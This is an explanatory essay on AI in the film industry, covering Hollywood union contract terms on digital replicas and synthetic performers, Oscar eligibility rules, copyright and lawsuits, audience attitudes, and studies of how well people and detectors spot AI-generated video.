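The average wholesale price of a car fell from about $2,130 in 1908 to $940 in 1912, based on dividing total wholesale value by the number sold in Cain's *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type*. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and had sold 15 million by 1927, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. Someone who judged cars by their price in 1908 would have concluded that they were luxuries for the rich.

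Early safety figures would have been misleading too. By crude estimates, the death rate roughly doubled between 1904 and 1909, to more than 45 deaths per 100 million miles. A careful observer could reasonably have thought that cars were becoming more dangerous as they spread, when they were about to become much safer.

AI video has also become cheaper and better within a few years, so criticisms based on its current faults may soon be out of date. This is the strongest point in Lucas's favour. It applies best to jobs where the producer cares only about the result, such as cutting an actor out of a background.

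Sanford offered 3-D as a counterexample. He had just taken his children to see *Minions & Monsters* in 3-D, but only because that showing was less crowded. The example shows that confident people in the film industry can be wrong about what is inevitable. It also shows that Lucas chose a technology that succeeded for his comparison, when he could have chosen one that failed, such as the airship. But 3-D raised production costs and ticket prices, while AI attracts studios mainly because it cuts costs. The failure of 3-D is therefore weak evidence that AI will fail.

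Sanford's other objection is better. Cars "suck", he writes, and people are "just forced to rely on them" because cars and lobbyists stand in the way of walkable towns and public transport. Many drivers would disagree that cars suck, but 92% of American households have a vehicle, and private vehicles account for 87% of trips, partly because Americans built their suburbs and shops for people who drive. Someone who lives miles from the nearest shop needs a car whether or not cars made the country better. Similarly, a director may use AI because the studio set her budget on the assumption that she would, so her use of it wouldn't show that she thought it was an improvement.

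### Do people watch films the way they take a bus?

Most passengers care whether they arrive safely and on time, and hardly any care who built the engine, but many people care who made a film. Lucas knows this. He says that Alan Ladd Jr., the Fox executive who backed *Star Wars*, "invested in me, not in the movie". His museum also displays original paintings and drawings, although visitors could see most of these images in a book.

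There is some experimental evidence for this preference. In *Humans versus AI*, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated paintings, some randomly labelled as human work. The human label alone tended to make people like a painting more and find it more profound. But participants were judging still pictures in an experiment, and a viewer absorbed in a two-hour thriller may not be thinking about who made the background.

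Kathleen Kennedy, the former head of Lucasfilm, told an AI summit that "Taste is so fundamental to the process of creating things". Fantha Tracks' *Kathleen Kennedy on the shortfalls of AI* took her to mean that art will always need people. That leaves open how many people it will need. Audiences know the names of a few directors and actors, but most couldn't name anyone who worked on the effects. Their interest in who made a film therefore protects a director like Christopher Nolan much better than it protects the effects workers who trace outlines around his actors.

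The number of horses gives a rough idea of what such a preference can save. The American Horse Council Foundation's *Economic Impact Report 2023* reports that the number of horses and similar animals in the United States fell from 25 million in 1920 to 3 million in 1960. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* now puts the number of horses at 6.65 million. The counts use different methods, so the size of the recovery is uncertain, but there are clearly far more horses than anyone needs for transport. People keep them for riding, racing and company, which a car can't replace.

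Filmmaking without AI could survive, as horses and photographic film have. That would disprove any claim that the old way must vanish. But it might not comfort the people who work in film now, since the horse population of 6.65 million is only about a quarter of what it was in 1920.

### What if the workers are the horses?

The man with the buggy in Lucas's comparison will probably be fine if he buys a car. The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in 1973, compared workers to the horses instead. In the early 1980s he warned that human workers could become less important to production, as horses had when farmers bought tractors. He thought expecting displaced workers to find jobs building the new machines made no more sense than expecting displaced horses to find jobs in the car industry.

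Farms lost 381,000 horses and mules in 1956. Csorba reports that about 49% of them were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

Leontief's comparison makes Lucas's sound much less cheerful, because it puts workers in the place of the horses. "That's progress" is a reasonable reply to a man attached to his buggy, but it doesn't help the horse that the car replaces. An effects artist who objects to AI may be worried that the studio will stop needing her, not just sentimental about old equipment.

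People do have advantages over horses. A horse was useful mainly for its strength, while an artist can find another use for what she knows, as Phil Tippett's animators did on *Jurassic Park*. People can also vote, strike and negotiate. Earlier machines created new kinds of work as well as destroying old ones, and many economists expect this to continue. But retraining helps only if AI can't soon do the new job too, and the projectionists' experience shows that some workers lose out even when others find new work.

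### What did the Luddites want?

The real Luddites, whom the Guardian's headline invoked, had a better argument than Lucas's man with the buggy.

Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) describes the Luddites as skilled workers who objected to who controlled the machines and who got the money. This fits the stocking makers of Nottinghamshire particularly well. They worked every day on the stocking frame, which dated from 1589, and had no general objection to machinery. They objected to employers who cut wages and to wider frames that made cloth for cheap stockings that soon fell apart, and they often left other machines alone.

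It fits less well in Yorkshire, where workers who finished woollen cloth by hand attacked machines that did their whole job. Many of them did want those machines gone, but they also had reason to fear poverty, a more serious concern than a preference for horses over cars.

The machines spread anyway, as Lucas would expect, but they spread with the government's help. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Brookings argues that people today should reject "the fatalism of techno-inevitability" and ask who decides how AI is used and who benefits. In the Luddites' case, Parliament decided both questions in the factory owners' favour and used the army to enforce its decision.

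## Can opposition change how AI is used in film?

Unlike the Luddites, who couldn't legally form a union, Hollywood's writers and actors have had unions since the 1930s. In 2023 both went on strike, partly over AI. They won contracts that set when a studio must ask someone before using AI and what it must pay, but that don't ban AI. In 2026 they negotiated terms that covered some of what the earlier contracts had left out.

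### What did the writers win?

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Henerson (2026), writing in the guild's magazine, recalls that studios were looking for ways to give more work to fewer writers, and that AI looked likely to help.

Under the contract that ended the strike, AI can't be a writer, a rule that mainly concerns money and credit. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for a new script, so without the rule a studio might have used a chatbot to write a bad first draft and hired a person to fix it at the lower rate. The contract doesn't count the chatbot's draft as a script or as source material, so whoever fixes it is treated as the first writer. A studio must also tell writers if anything it gives them came from AI, and it can't make them use AI.

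Under the guild's contract, writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. Showbiz411 was therefore wrong to headline its reprint of the guild's summary "A.I. Banned." The contract also doesn't stop an executive from asking a chatbot for ideas.

The 2026 contract keeps all of this until May 2030 and adds a rule about AI training. In its summary, the WGA says that studios must notify it if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The full text, also from the WGA, requires notice only if the studio gets paid, the licence goes to an unaffiliated company, and the public can buy or use the system. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

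The clause guarantees writers a discussion but no payment, and the guild can't veto the licence. The clause also doesn't require a studio to notify anyone when it trains a private model for its own use.

The writers had other priorities in 2026. Their health fund was running short, and their guild got the companies to promise $280 million in new contributions. That may have left the guild with little bargaining power on AI.

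### What if a studio wants to use an actor again?

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023. Its main AI rules cover digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) describes the 2023 terms, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the changes to them.

A studio that wants to scan an actor must give 48 hours' notice and get the actor's consent in a statement that the actor signs or initials separately from the rest of the contract. Since 2026, the studio has also needed "an articulable business reason" for requesting the scan, though it doesn't automatically have to tell the actor what the reason is.

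An actor can refuse to be scanned, but the studio can then refuse to hire her. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, acknowledges this and says producers were already requiring scans as a condition of employment, but less openly. A star can probably refuse and keep the part, but an actor with two lines may not feel that she has much choice.

If a studio scans an actor for a digital replica on a day when she isn't otherwise working or being paid, she gets a day's pay. The studio then owns the replica, but according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), it can't use the replica without her consent and, in most cases, further payment.

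During editing, the studio decides to add some scenes using the replica. It needs her consent for a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do. It must also estimate how long she would have taken to perform the scenes herself. If the answer is four days, it owes her

4 × $3,000 = $12,000

and residuals, the payments actors receive when a film is shown again, if she would have earned them in person. The studio makes the estimate, although it has to do so in good faith and by objective criteria. It owes nothing extra if her original fee would have covered those days anyway, or if the replica appears in a scene that she also performed in.

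Two years later, the studio wants the replica for a sequel. Her earlier consent doesn't cover this, so the studio must ask again. It could have obtained consent for the sequel when it first hired her, but only by naming the project, describing the use and also employing her on the sequel. The last condition wouldn't apply if she had died before the sequel went into production.

This time the guaranteed minimum is only the union's ordinary day rate, about $1,280 since July 2026, plus any residuals. So her protection on the sequel comes mostly from being able to refuse. She can ask for far more than the minimum if the studio needs her character, but otherwise the studio can write her out.

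If a performer dies, her consent continues unless she limited it. For a use she never agreed to, the studio has to ask whoever represents her estate, or the union if it can't find anyone.

### What changed for actors in 2026?

Several of the 2026 terms repair weak points in the 2023 contract.

| What the studio does | 2023 terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a replica from film footage, without a scan | Arguably not covered, because the definition required the actor's "physical participation" | Same protection as for a scan |
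| Changes a performance after filming | No consent needed if it stayed substantially "as scripted" | Only a script the actor had received by the last day of filming the scene counts |
| Uses a replica to dub the actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Uses a replica that it didn't make itself | Consent needed, but no minimum fee | At least the day rate, plus residuals |
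| Uses a replica during a strike | No specific rule | Forbidden where the actor could refuse the work |

Without the rule about scripts, a studio could write new lines after filming, use software to change the actress's mouth and voice, and argue that the result matched the script. The strike rule protects the union's bargaining power, since a strike would achieve less if studios could finish their films with replicas.

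The studio also remains responsible for its obligations after selling the replica, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the same rules.

Extras must also consent before a studio makes a replica of them. But the 2023 rules exempt "tiling", in which a crew films a small group several times and combines the shots into a crowd. Studios used tiling long before generative AI.

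Enforcement is weaker than the list of rights suggests. The union can take a dispute to arbitration, but if a studio alters a performance without permission, the 2023 terms limit the remedy to money. The actor might be paid, but the altered scene could stay in the film over her objections.

Members ratified the 2026 deal on 4 June with 91.42% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reported turnout of only about 19%, so roughly 17% of eligible members voted for it. That is not strong support, but there was no sign of a revolt, and Dalton describes the negotiations as free of drama.

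### Can a studio cast an AI actor?

Replicas copy a real person. The union uses the term "synthetics" for characters that aren't supposed to be anyone in particular, such as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" from the production company Particle6.

In 2023 the studios agreed to tell the actors' union before putting a synthetic performer in a human role that an actor would otherwise have played, and to bargain over payment, "if any". In 2026 they added that they don't intend to use one in such a role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must also show that it adds something a digital replica of a real actor couldn't.

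Nobody can be sure what "significant additional value" means until an arbitrator rules on it. The studios' most obvious reason to use a synthetic would be to save money. It would be odd if that alone were enough, but the summary doesn't rule that out.

The new penalty may matter more than the definition because an arbitrator can now award more than an actor would have earned in the role. If awards were capped at the actor's earnings, a studio that broke the rule over a $30,000 part would pay no more than if it had followed the rule.

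The restriction still has a large gap, because a character counts as a synthetic only if no human provides the voice. A producer could avoid it by generating a character's face and body and hiring only a voice actor. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* has human voices throughout, so its characters wouldn't count as synthetics even if the union's rules applied to the film.

The rules also bind only companies that have signed the contract. The studios have signed, but an AI start-up that hasn't can cast without following the rules. If a studio licenses actors' performances to train a commercial AI system, the actors' union has the same right to notice and a meeting as the writers. The contract also qualifies remuneration with "if any", so payment isn't guaranteed.

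Directors ratified a contract on 25 June, while Christopher Nolan was president of their union. *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* (Ray, 2026) presents it mainly as a response to the shortage of work. TV animation actors ratified new contracts in October, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026).

These contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios wanted the extra year for stability, and SAG-AFTRA says it agreed only after the studios made it worthwhile. But video models change quickly, and the writers and actors won't negotiate their main contracts again until 2030. If a new tool makes it possible to get around the rules in 2027, they may have to wait three years to negotiate a fix.

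### Can an AI film win an Oscar?

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, tightened its AI rules on 1 May 2026. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) require nominated acting roles to be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and screenplays to be "human-authored". The Academy can also ask a film's makers how they used AI and how much of the work people did.

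NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) called the new rules a blow for Tilly Norwood, whose Instagram account had said in March, "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!" They are a smaller blow for AI in general. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) points out that the rules don't ban AI and leave voters to judge whether people were in charge of a film's creative direction.

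Adrien Brody won the 2025 Best Actor award for *The Brutalist*, which used AI to correct its actors' Hungarian. He would probably still be eligible, because he gave the performance that the software adjusted. It is harder to say how much a writer can take from a chatbot before a script no longer counts as human-authored. The Academy can ask how a script was written, but it relies heavily on honest answers.

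The AI-generated film *Gods Don't Give Gifts* was not on the Academy's record list of 38 films eligible for Best Animated Feature, published on 23 November, according to *O primeiro filme feito com IA não participará do Oscar* (Martins, 2026). *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that the Academy's definition of animation emphasises human involvement in creating movement and bringing characters to life, and that the committee decided the film didn't meet it.

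Its producer, Edward Saatchi, said he would appeal, arguing that AI was a creative tool and hadn't replaced human creativity. His argument has some support, since Zack London wrote the script and people provided the voices and music. But the rule concerns movement, which a video generation model produced.

The filmmakers also submitted it for Best Director, Adapted Screenplay and Visual Effects, so it isn't out of the Oscars altogether. The effects category could be awkward because Academy members must watch reels of shots before and after the effects work to vote in the final round, and a shot that began as random noise has no useful "before" version to show.

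The Academy's president, Lynette Howell Taylor, expects to keep revising the rules. In an October interview at the Tokyo film festival, reported in IT之家's *奥斯卡定调* (2026), she said that AI was already part of effects and post-production, but that people had to drive the process. She said the Academy would have to deal with copyright and disclosure.

Festivals need formal rules less, because their programmers choose the films and can reject one without giving a reason. Festival choices also now matter more at the Oscars, because a non-English film can qualify for the international award by winning the top prize at Cannes, Venice, Berlin or one of three other festivals, even if no country has submitted it. The Academy would still ask who made an AI film that qualified this way.

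Only filmmakers who want an Oscar have to follow the Academy's rules. The Academy therefore has real influence over prestige dramas, which often depend on awards for publicity, but little over a streaming series or an action film with no chance of an acting nomination.

### Who owns an AI film?

Copyright may give studios a better reason to keep people involved. American law protects only work with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case a year later.

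Most filmmakers claim authorship for themselves, not for the software. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't currently give a person enough control over the result to be its author. The model still determines how even a long prompt is carried out, and trying again until something good appears doesn't change that.

The best argument for copyright in AI-assisted film comes from photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, chosen his clothes and arranged the light. A director who gives a model sketches, reference pictures and precise camera moves is doing something fairly similar. The Copyright Office accepts part of this argument: copyright can cover a person's own drawing where it is still recognisable in the output, human changes to the output, and a creative arrangement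 of it.

For *Hell Grind*, this probably means that the script and the edit are protected, because people wrote the script and chose and arranged the clips. A single six-second clip might not be protected. A rival couldn't copy the whole film, but it might be able to use a generated monster in an advertisement.

This matters a great deal to a company like Disney, which makes much of its money from characters and would not want the next Yoda to be free for anyone to use. But opponents of AI did little to create this obstacle, because the rule that copyright requires a human author is far older than generative AI. The obstacle could also weaken as new tools give artists more control.

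### Are the studios fighting AI or buying it?

In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, whose software generates pictures from written descriptions. In their complaint, they called Midjourney a "bottomless pit of plagiarism" and showed it producing characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit that September, and the three companies also sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo.

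Midjourney replied that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. It also said that people at the studios used its product.

The money at stake is modest. Disney and Universal listed about 150 works, and the law allows up to $150,000 for each one that a company copied wilfully:

150 × $150,000 = $22.5 million

According to the studios, Midjourney took in $300 million in 2024, so even the maximum damages would be less than a month's revenue. A court order to stop producing the characters, or to stop using a model trained on them, would hurt the company much more.

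The Midjourney case hadn't gone to trial by early 2026, and earlier rulings about AI don't settle it. In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with AI companies that had trained on books, though one warned that such training would often be illegal if it damaged the market for the originals. Anthropic won on training but then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had also downloaded pirated copies. The studios have an advantage those authors lacked, because they can show a judge images of Darth Vader that Midjourney generated.

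Even if the studios won, film workers might gain very little, because the studios own the films and object to companies using them without paying. Studios can still allow AI training on their films, as Lionsgate did in 2024 when it let the AI company Runway train a model on its library for Lionsgate's own use. The project reportedly struggled because one studio's films weren't enough to train a good model. Such a private model appears to fall outside the notice clauses that writers and actors won in 2026.

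Disney agreed to license its characters for Sora six months after it sued Midjourney. The deal ended because OpenAI closed Sora, not because of protests.

Protest did change Sora earlier. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it expected copyright owners to opt out if they didn't want their characters used. Within days, after an outcry, it promised them more control, closer to an opt-in system. Later in October, it strengthened its safeguards for people's likenesses after the actor Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA complained about videos of him. An AI company that wants to do business with Hollywood has good reason to respond to its complaints, but other companies may not change unless a court orders them to.

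### Does the law protect an actor's face?

Some state laws help actors on non-union productions, which union contracts don't cover. Since January 2025, California law has limited contract clauses that let a digital replica do work the actor would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause can be unenforceable if it doesn't describe the use clearly enough and the actor had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating it. New York has a similar law.

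Another California law covers performers who have died within the past 70 years. A producer who puts a replica of one in a film without permission from whoever controls the rights owes $10,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater. The law has exceptions for uses such as satire and documentaries. $10,000 is about 0.014% of the $70 million budget of *Killing Satoshi*, so the law will deter a big studio only if the actual losses are large or the bad publicity would do more harm than the payment.

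Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices as well as their faces. It also lets them sue a company whose tool exists mainly to make unauthorised copies. A proposed federal law, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone in the country a right over replicas of themselves. Its supporters reintroduced it in April 2025, but Congress hadn't passed it by early 2026.

These laws protect recognisable people. But a model can learn from thousands of actors and generate a face that doesn't look like any of them, and then no one has an obvious claim. An actor who loses a part to that face is in much the same legal position as one who loses it to another actor, even though no actor was hired.

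### Will audiences refuse to watch?

Audiences could change how studios use AI more than any contract could, since studios won't keep making films that nobody will pay to see. Nolan believes people have already rejected AI, but there is much better evidence of what they say about it than of what they watch.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and asked how important it is that people can tell whether pictures, videos or text came from AI or from a person. About 76% said it was extremely or very important. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

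Neither answer shows that people would avoid an AI film. Someone can want to know whether a film was made with AI and still watch it. Pew also asked about pictures, videos and text together, so people may have been thinking of fake news when they answered. A viewer who dislikes being deceived by a news clip may not mind an AI-generated creature in a film.

Ticket sales are a better test, but few figures are available. Lang (2026), in *China’s First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days*, covers *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which reportedly cost $1.5 million to make. Forecasts suggested that it would earn less than a third of that at the box office.

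The loss was probably worse than those figures suggest, because cinemas and distributors keep much of the ticket money. If the producers received 40%, the first 11 days would have brought them

$253,000 × 0.4 = about $101,000

and they would have needed $3.75 million in ticket sales to recover their costs. AI had made the film cheap, but not cheap enough for an audience that small.

This is evidence against the idea that novelty would sell an AI film, but weaker evidence that people stayed away because of the AI. Plenty of small films without famous actors fail, and Chinese audiences may not share American attitudes to AI. To separate the effects, a researcher could show the same trailer to two random groups, tell only one group that AI made the film, and offer both a discounted ticket. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues ran a roughly similar experiment with paintings, but without offering tickets.

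*Gods Don't Give Gifts* should provide some American figures. Inquisitr reports that Saatchi is selling it to cinemas as animation, and El Khyat gives its wider release date as 22 January 2027. London's online following will make a success hard to interpret, because it might show only that his fans turned up. A failure would be more informative, since those fans already like his AI shorts.

Netflix has shown no sign of losing subscribers in large numbers over the AI in its titles, which suggests that opposition may not change how studios use it. But people can't boycott AI they don't notice, so the effect of opposition may depend largely on whether studios have to label its use.

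### Has opposition slowed AI down?

Opposition has probably slowed some uses of AI in film, but nobody can say by how much, because there is no count of the replicas that studios decided not to make. A studio that wants to put an actor's replica in a sequel has to find her, describe the scene, get her signature and pay her. That takes time, and some producers will decide to hire her to perform instead. Uncertainty about copyright gives them another reason for caution.

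Opposition does not appear to have stopped the use of AI in film overall. Netflix bought Ben Affleck's AI company in the same year that writers, actors and directors signed new contracts. Those contracts are written on the assumption that studios will use AI, and they set payments for some uses.

Cost sometimes has the same effect as opposition, as it did with Sora, but that obstacle can disappear quickly when the technology gets cheaper. The actors' right to refuse a replica, however, applies no matter how good the replica is.

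The unions have done most for recognisable actors and credited writers. Effects artists have much less protection. Many have no union contract, and studios can send much of their work to companies in other countries. A studio has to ask an actor before replacing their face, but it usually doesn't have to ask effects artists before using software for tracing and background work.

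## Can AI tell what is fake and where it came from?

Audiences can't avoid AI in films unless somebody can tell them where it is. Lucas thinks AI can do this and that humans aren't smart enough to do it. He has a point about people, who are usually only a little better than chance at spotting fakes. But detection software that does well on familiar test clips often does no better than chance on new ones, and the best ways of tracing where a picture came from depend more on record-keeping than on AI.

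### How well can people spot AI?

*As good as chance*, a review of how well people detect fakes, pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right 55.5% of the time, with a margin of uncertainty from 48.9% to 62.1%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. They scored 53.2% on images, 57.3% on video and 62.1% on audio. The audio figure comes from only eight measurements, and the true value could be anywhere from 38% to 83%. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) covers nine studies of fake faces, and in many of them people without training did little better than chance on the best fakes.

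The pooled review covers papers its researchers found in 2024, so it can't include the latest video models. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They correctly judged whether a clip was real or generated 62.5% of the time, and did almost equally well on both kinds.

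An average like that can hide large differences between models. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers averaged 60%. They recognised 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. Different models made the two sets, so the gap may not be due to the written descriptions. Viewers also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI.

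*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could recognise AI-generated clips of wars, disasters and other public events. Reviewers recognised 75.8% of the clips from OmniWeaving, an open-source model, as AI-generated, but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. They also mistook 22.8% of the genuine clips for AI. 633 of the generated clips fooled all five people who judged them.

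*Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for humans. Forty people watched five-second clips of physical events, half of them generated by Veo 3.1, and correctly judged whether a clip was AI-generated 78.4% of the time. They saw each clip twice and knew that some were AI. On the second viewing they started looking for mistakes, such as a drinks dispenser that kept pouring while the water level stayed the same. Someone following a story in a cinema sees each shot once and has little reason to look for such mistakes.

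Fake voices may be harder to detect than the pooled figure suggests. Sarfraz and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners mistook an AI copy of a voice for the real person about 80% of the time. That should worry actors, because hours of clean recordings of their voices are already available.

"Humans can't" is therefore too strong. People can often spot AI when they know to look for it and the model makes visible mistakes. But one person's opinion of one clip is unreliable, however sure that person is. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study overestimated their rank by almost 13 places out of 100. The weakest quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%.

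### Are people getting better at it?

The A.V. Club objected to Lucas's claim, arguing that "a lot of people are quickly developing the ability to tell" when something is AI. Some evidence supports this. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people with more AI experience made fewer mistakes about fake videos. Xue and colleagues also found that frequent AI users did better, though they also overrated themselves.

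A short course also made American government analysts better at judging images, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). *As good as chance* puts accuracy at 65.1% when people had help such as feedback or AI support. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found 62.2% accuracy for faces in experiments designed to improve detection. These are gains, but people in the last two studies still got more than a third of their answers wrong.

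Practice alone may do less. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran an online game with difficult pictures. Players averaged 54% and improved little over repeated attempts. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) told 110 people the right answer after every clip, then showed them the same clips again. Accuracy rose by only 5 points on one set of videos and 9 on another. Some of that gain must come from memory, so the improvement on unfamiliar clips would probably be smaller.

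The closest test of The A.V. Club's idea comes from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community where people post pictures and videos for others to judge. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) compared the group's verdicts with the right answers on 285 posts from about a year. The group was right 72.3% of the time, better than most individuals do in experiments. It missed 24 of the 119 AI posts and labeled 55 of the 166 real posts as AI.

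The group's overall accuracy showed no significant change over the year, but members became more suspicious. They seemed to catch more AI posts, but they also mistook more real posts for AI, and the odds of that mistake rose by about 16% a month. Someone who calls everything AI will never miss a fake, so anyone who feels they are getting better at spotting AI should also count how often they mistake real footage for AI. Too much suspicion also makes it easier for someone caught on genuine video to claim it is fake.

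The Reddit users may also have relied on the wrong clues. About 70% of the reasoning in their comments concerned things they could see or hear, such as lighting, anatomy or strange movements, while only 4% involved tracing the post to its source. Developers can fix a badly drawn hand in the next model, but finding the original upload remains useful however good the models get. Contrary to Lucas's view, humans can also do this, although it takes more time than most people will spend on a clip.

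### How do detectors work?

To build a detector, developers collect a large number of real and generated clips and label each one. A neural network examines a clip and gives it a score, *p*, between 0 (certainly real) and 1 (certainly AI). For a generated clip, a common training method gives the network a penalty of

−ln(*p*)

For a fake clip, a score *p* of 0.9 brings a penalty of about 0.11, and a score of 0.3 brings about 1.20. For a real clip, the penalty is −ln(1 − *p*). As with a video generation model, training makes many small adjustments to the network, in this case to reduce the penalty. The network may learn to detect blurred textures, unnatural movement, or speech that doesn't match the lips, without anyone specifying which clues to use.

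The developers then choose a threshold, the score at which the detector gives a warning. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Guessing gives 50% and perfect sorting gives 100%.

Detectors can do very well on a familiar set of clips. The best evidence for Lucas's claim is an earlier comparison, cited by Hashmi and colleagues, in which detectors scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on fake audio and video, while people scored 63.3% on the same material.

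Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors a harder test. They had nine video generation models continue the scene from the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips. The detectors' AUC had been between 67.6% and 98.6% on public test sets. On the new clips, their average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the video model. In 26 of the 63 pairings of detector and video model, the AUC was below 50%, which means the detector tended to score genuine clips as more likely to be fake than the generated ones.

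A detector can also get the right answer for a bad reason. Skyra, a newer system that analyses video with a language model, did fairly well on the 633 fakes that had fooled all five reviewers. Its two versions averaged 72.0% and 74.5% across those clips and the matching real ones. When the researchers replaced the time stamps on the frames with frame numbers, both versions fell to 53.7%. Skyra had apparently relied on the timing information, which is weak evidence of whether the pictures are real.

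Ordinary sharing makes fakes harder to detect. Liang and colleagues imitated it by recompressing clips, halving their width and height, reducing them to eight frames a second and adding a news logo. For five setups using Skyra or a similar detector, the average share of fakes caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Compression also removes some of the fine detail that might show where a picture came from.

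Detectors vary widely in how well they identify fakes from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected fakes shared on social media or sent to a detection service, from 88 websites in 52 languages. The open-source video detectors it tested lost half their earlier AUC, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, which left them no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better but not as well as human forensic analysts, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none reached 90% accuracy. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) improved a simple open-source image detector from 63% to 81% on the same collection, so better methods can close some of the gap.

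| Detectors | Measure | Earlier test sets | Harder or online material | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video | Accuracy | 87.5–97.5% | – | Hashmi and colleagues |
| Seven image and video detectors | AUC | 67.6–98.6% | 43.9–57.3%, averaged by model | Liang and colleagues |
| Open-source video | AUC | – | 50% lower | *Deepfake-Eval-2024* |
| Open-source audio | AUC | – | 48% lower | *Deepfake-Eval-2024* |
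| Open-source images | AUC | – | 45% lower | *Deepfake-Eval-2024* |
| Best commercial image detector | Accuracy | – | 82% | *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* |

The material differs from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. Liang and colleagues also made their own fakes, and starting each one from a real picture made the test unusually hard. But *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which used political fakes from social media, also found that detectors from universities and government weren't ready for use.

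*Is this real?* compared people with software and found that the software was better at recognising fake still images, while people were better at recognising fake video. Lucas therefore has the comparison backwards for video, the medium he worked in, at least for the software in that study.

Even a good detector can show only that a clip is probably AI-generated. Developers can train one to estimate which model made the clip, since each model may leave slightly different traces, but the detector won't have learned the traces of a new model. It also can't identify the person who typed the prompt, because nothing in the picture records who that was.

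### How often would a warning be right?

Suppose a website receives 10,000 clips, 100 of them AI-made. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly marks 5% of the genuine clips as AI (its false positive rate). These figures are assumed, and they are far better than those of the detectors in Liang and colleagues' test.

| | Detector gives a warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 95 | 5 | 100 |
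| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detector gives 590 warnings, and 95 of them are right:

95 ÷ 590 = about 16%

The detector wrongly flags only a small share of genuine clips as fake, but there are 99 times as many genuine clips as fakes. So five of every six people whose clips it flags would have posted a genuine one.

The share of warnings that are right depends heavily on how common AI clips are. If 5,000 of the 10,000 clips were AI, the same detector would catch 4,750 of them and wrongly flag 250 genuine ones, so 95% of its warnings would be right. Customers therefore can't work out from an advertised "95% accuracy" alone how many of the warnings they get will be right.

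Cutting false positives also helps. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector in the first example would wrongly flag 99 genuine clips, and about half its warnings would be right. But real detectors may have to miss most fakes to keep false positives low. When Liang and colleagues allowed their seven detectors to flag 5% of genuine clips, the detectors caught an average of only 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the model. At best, a detector with those rates would catch seven or eight of the 100 fakes and raise the same 495 false alarms, so about 1.5% of its warnings would be right, compared with 1% if clips were picked at random.

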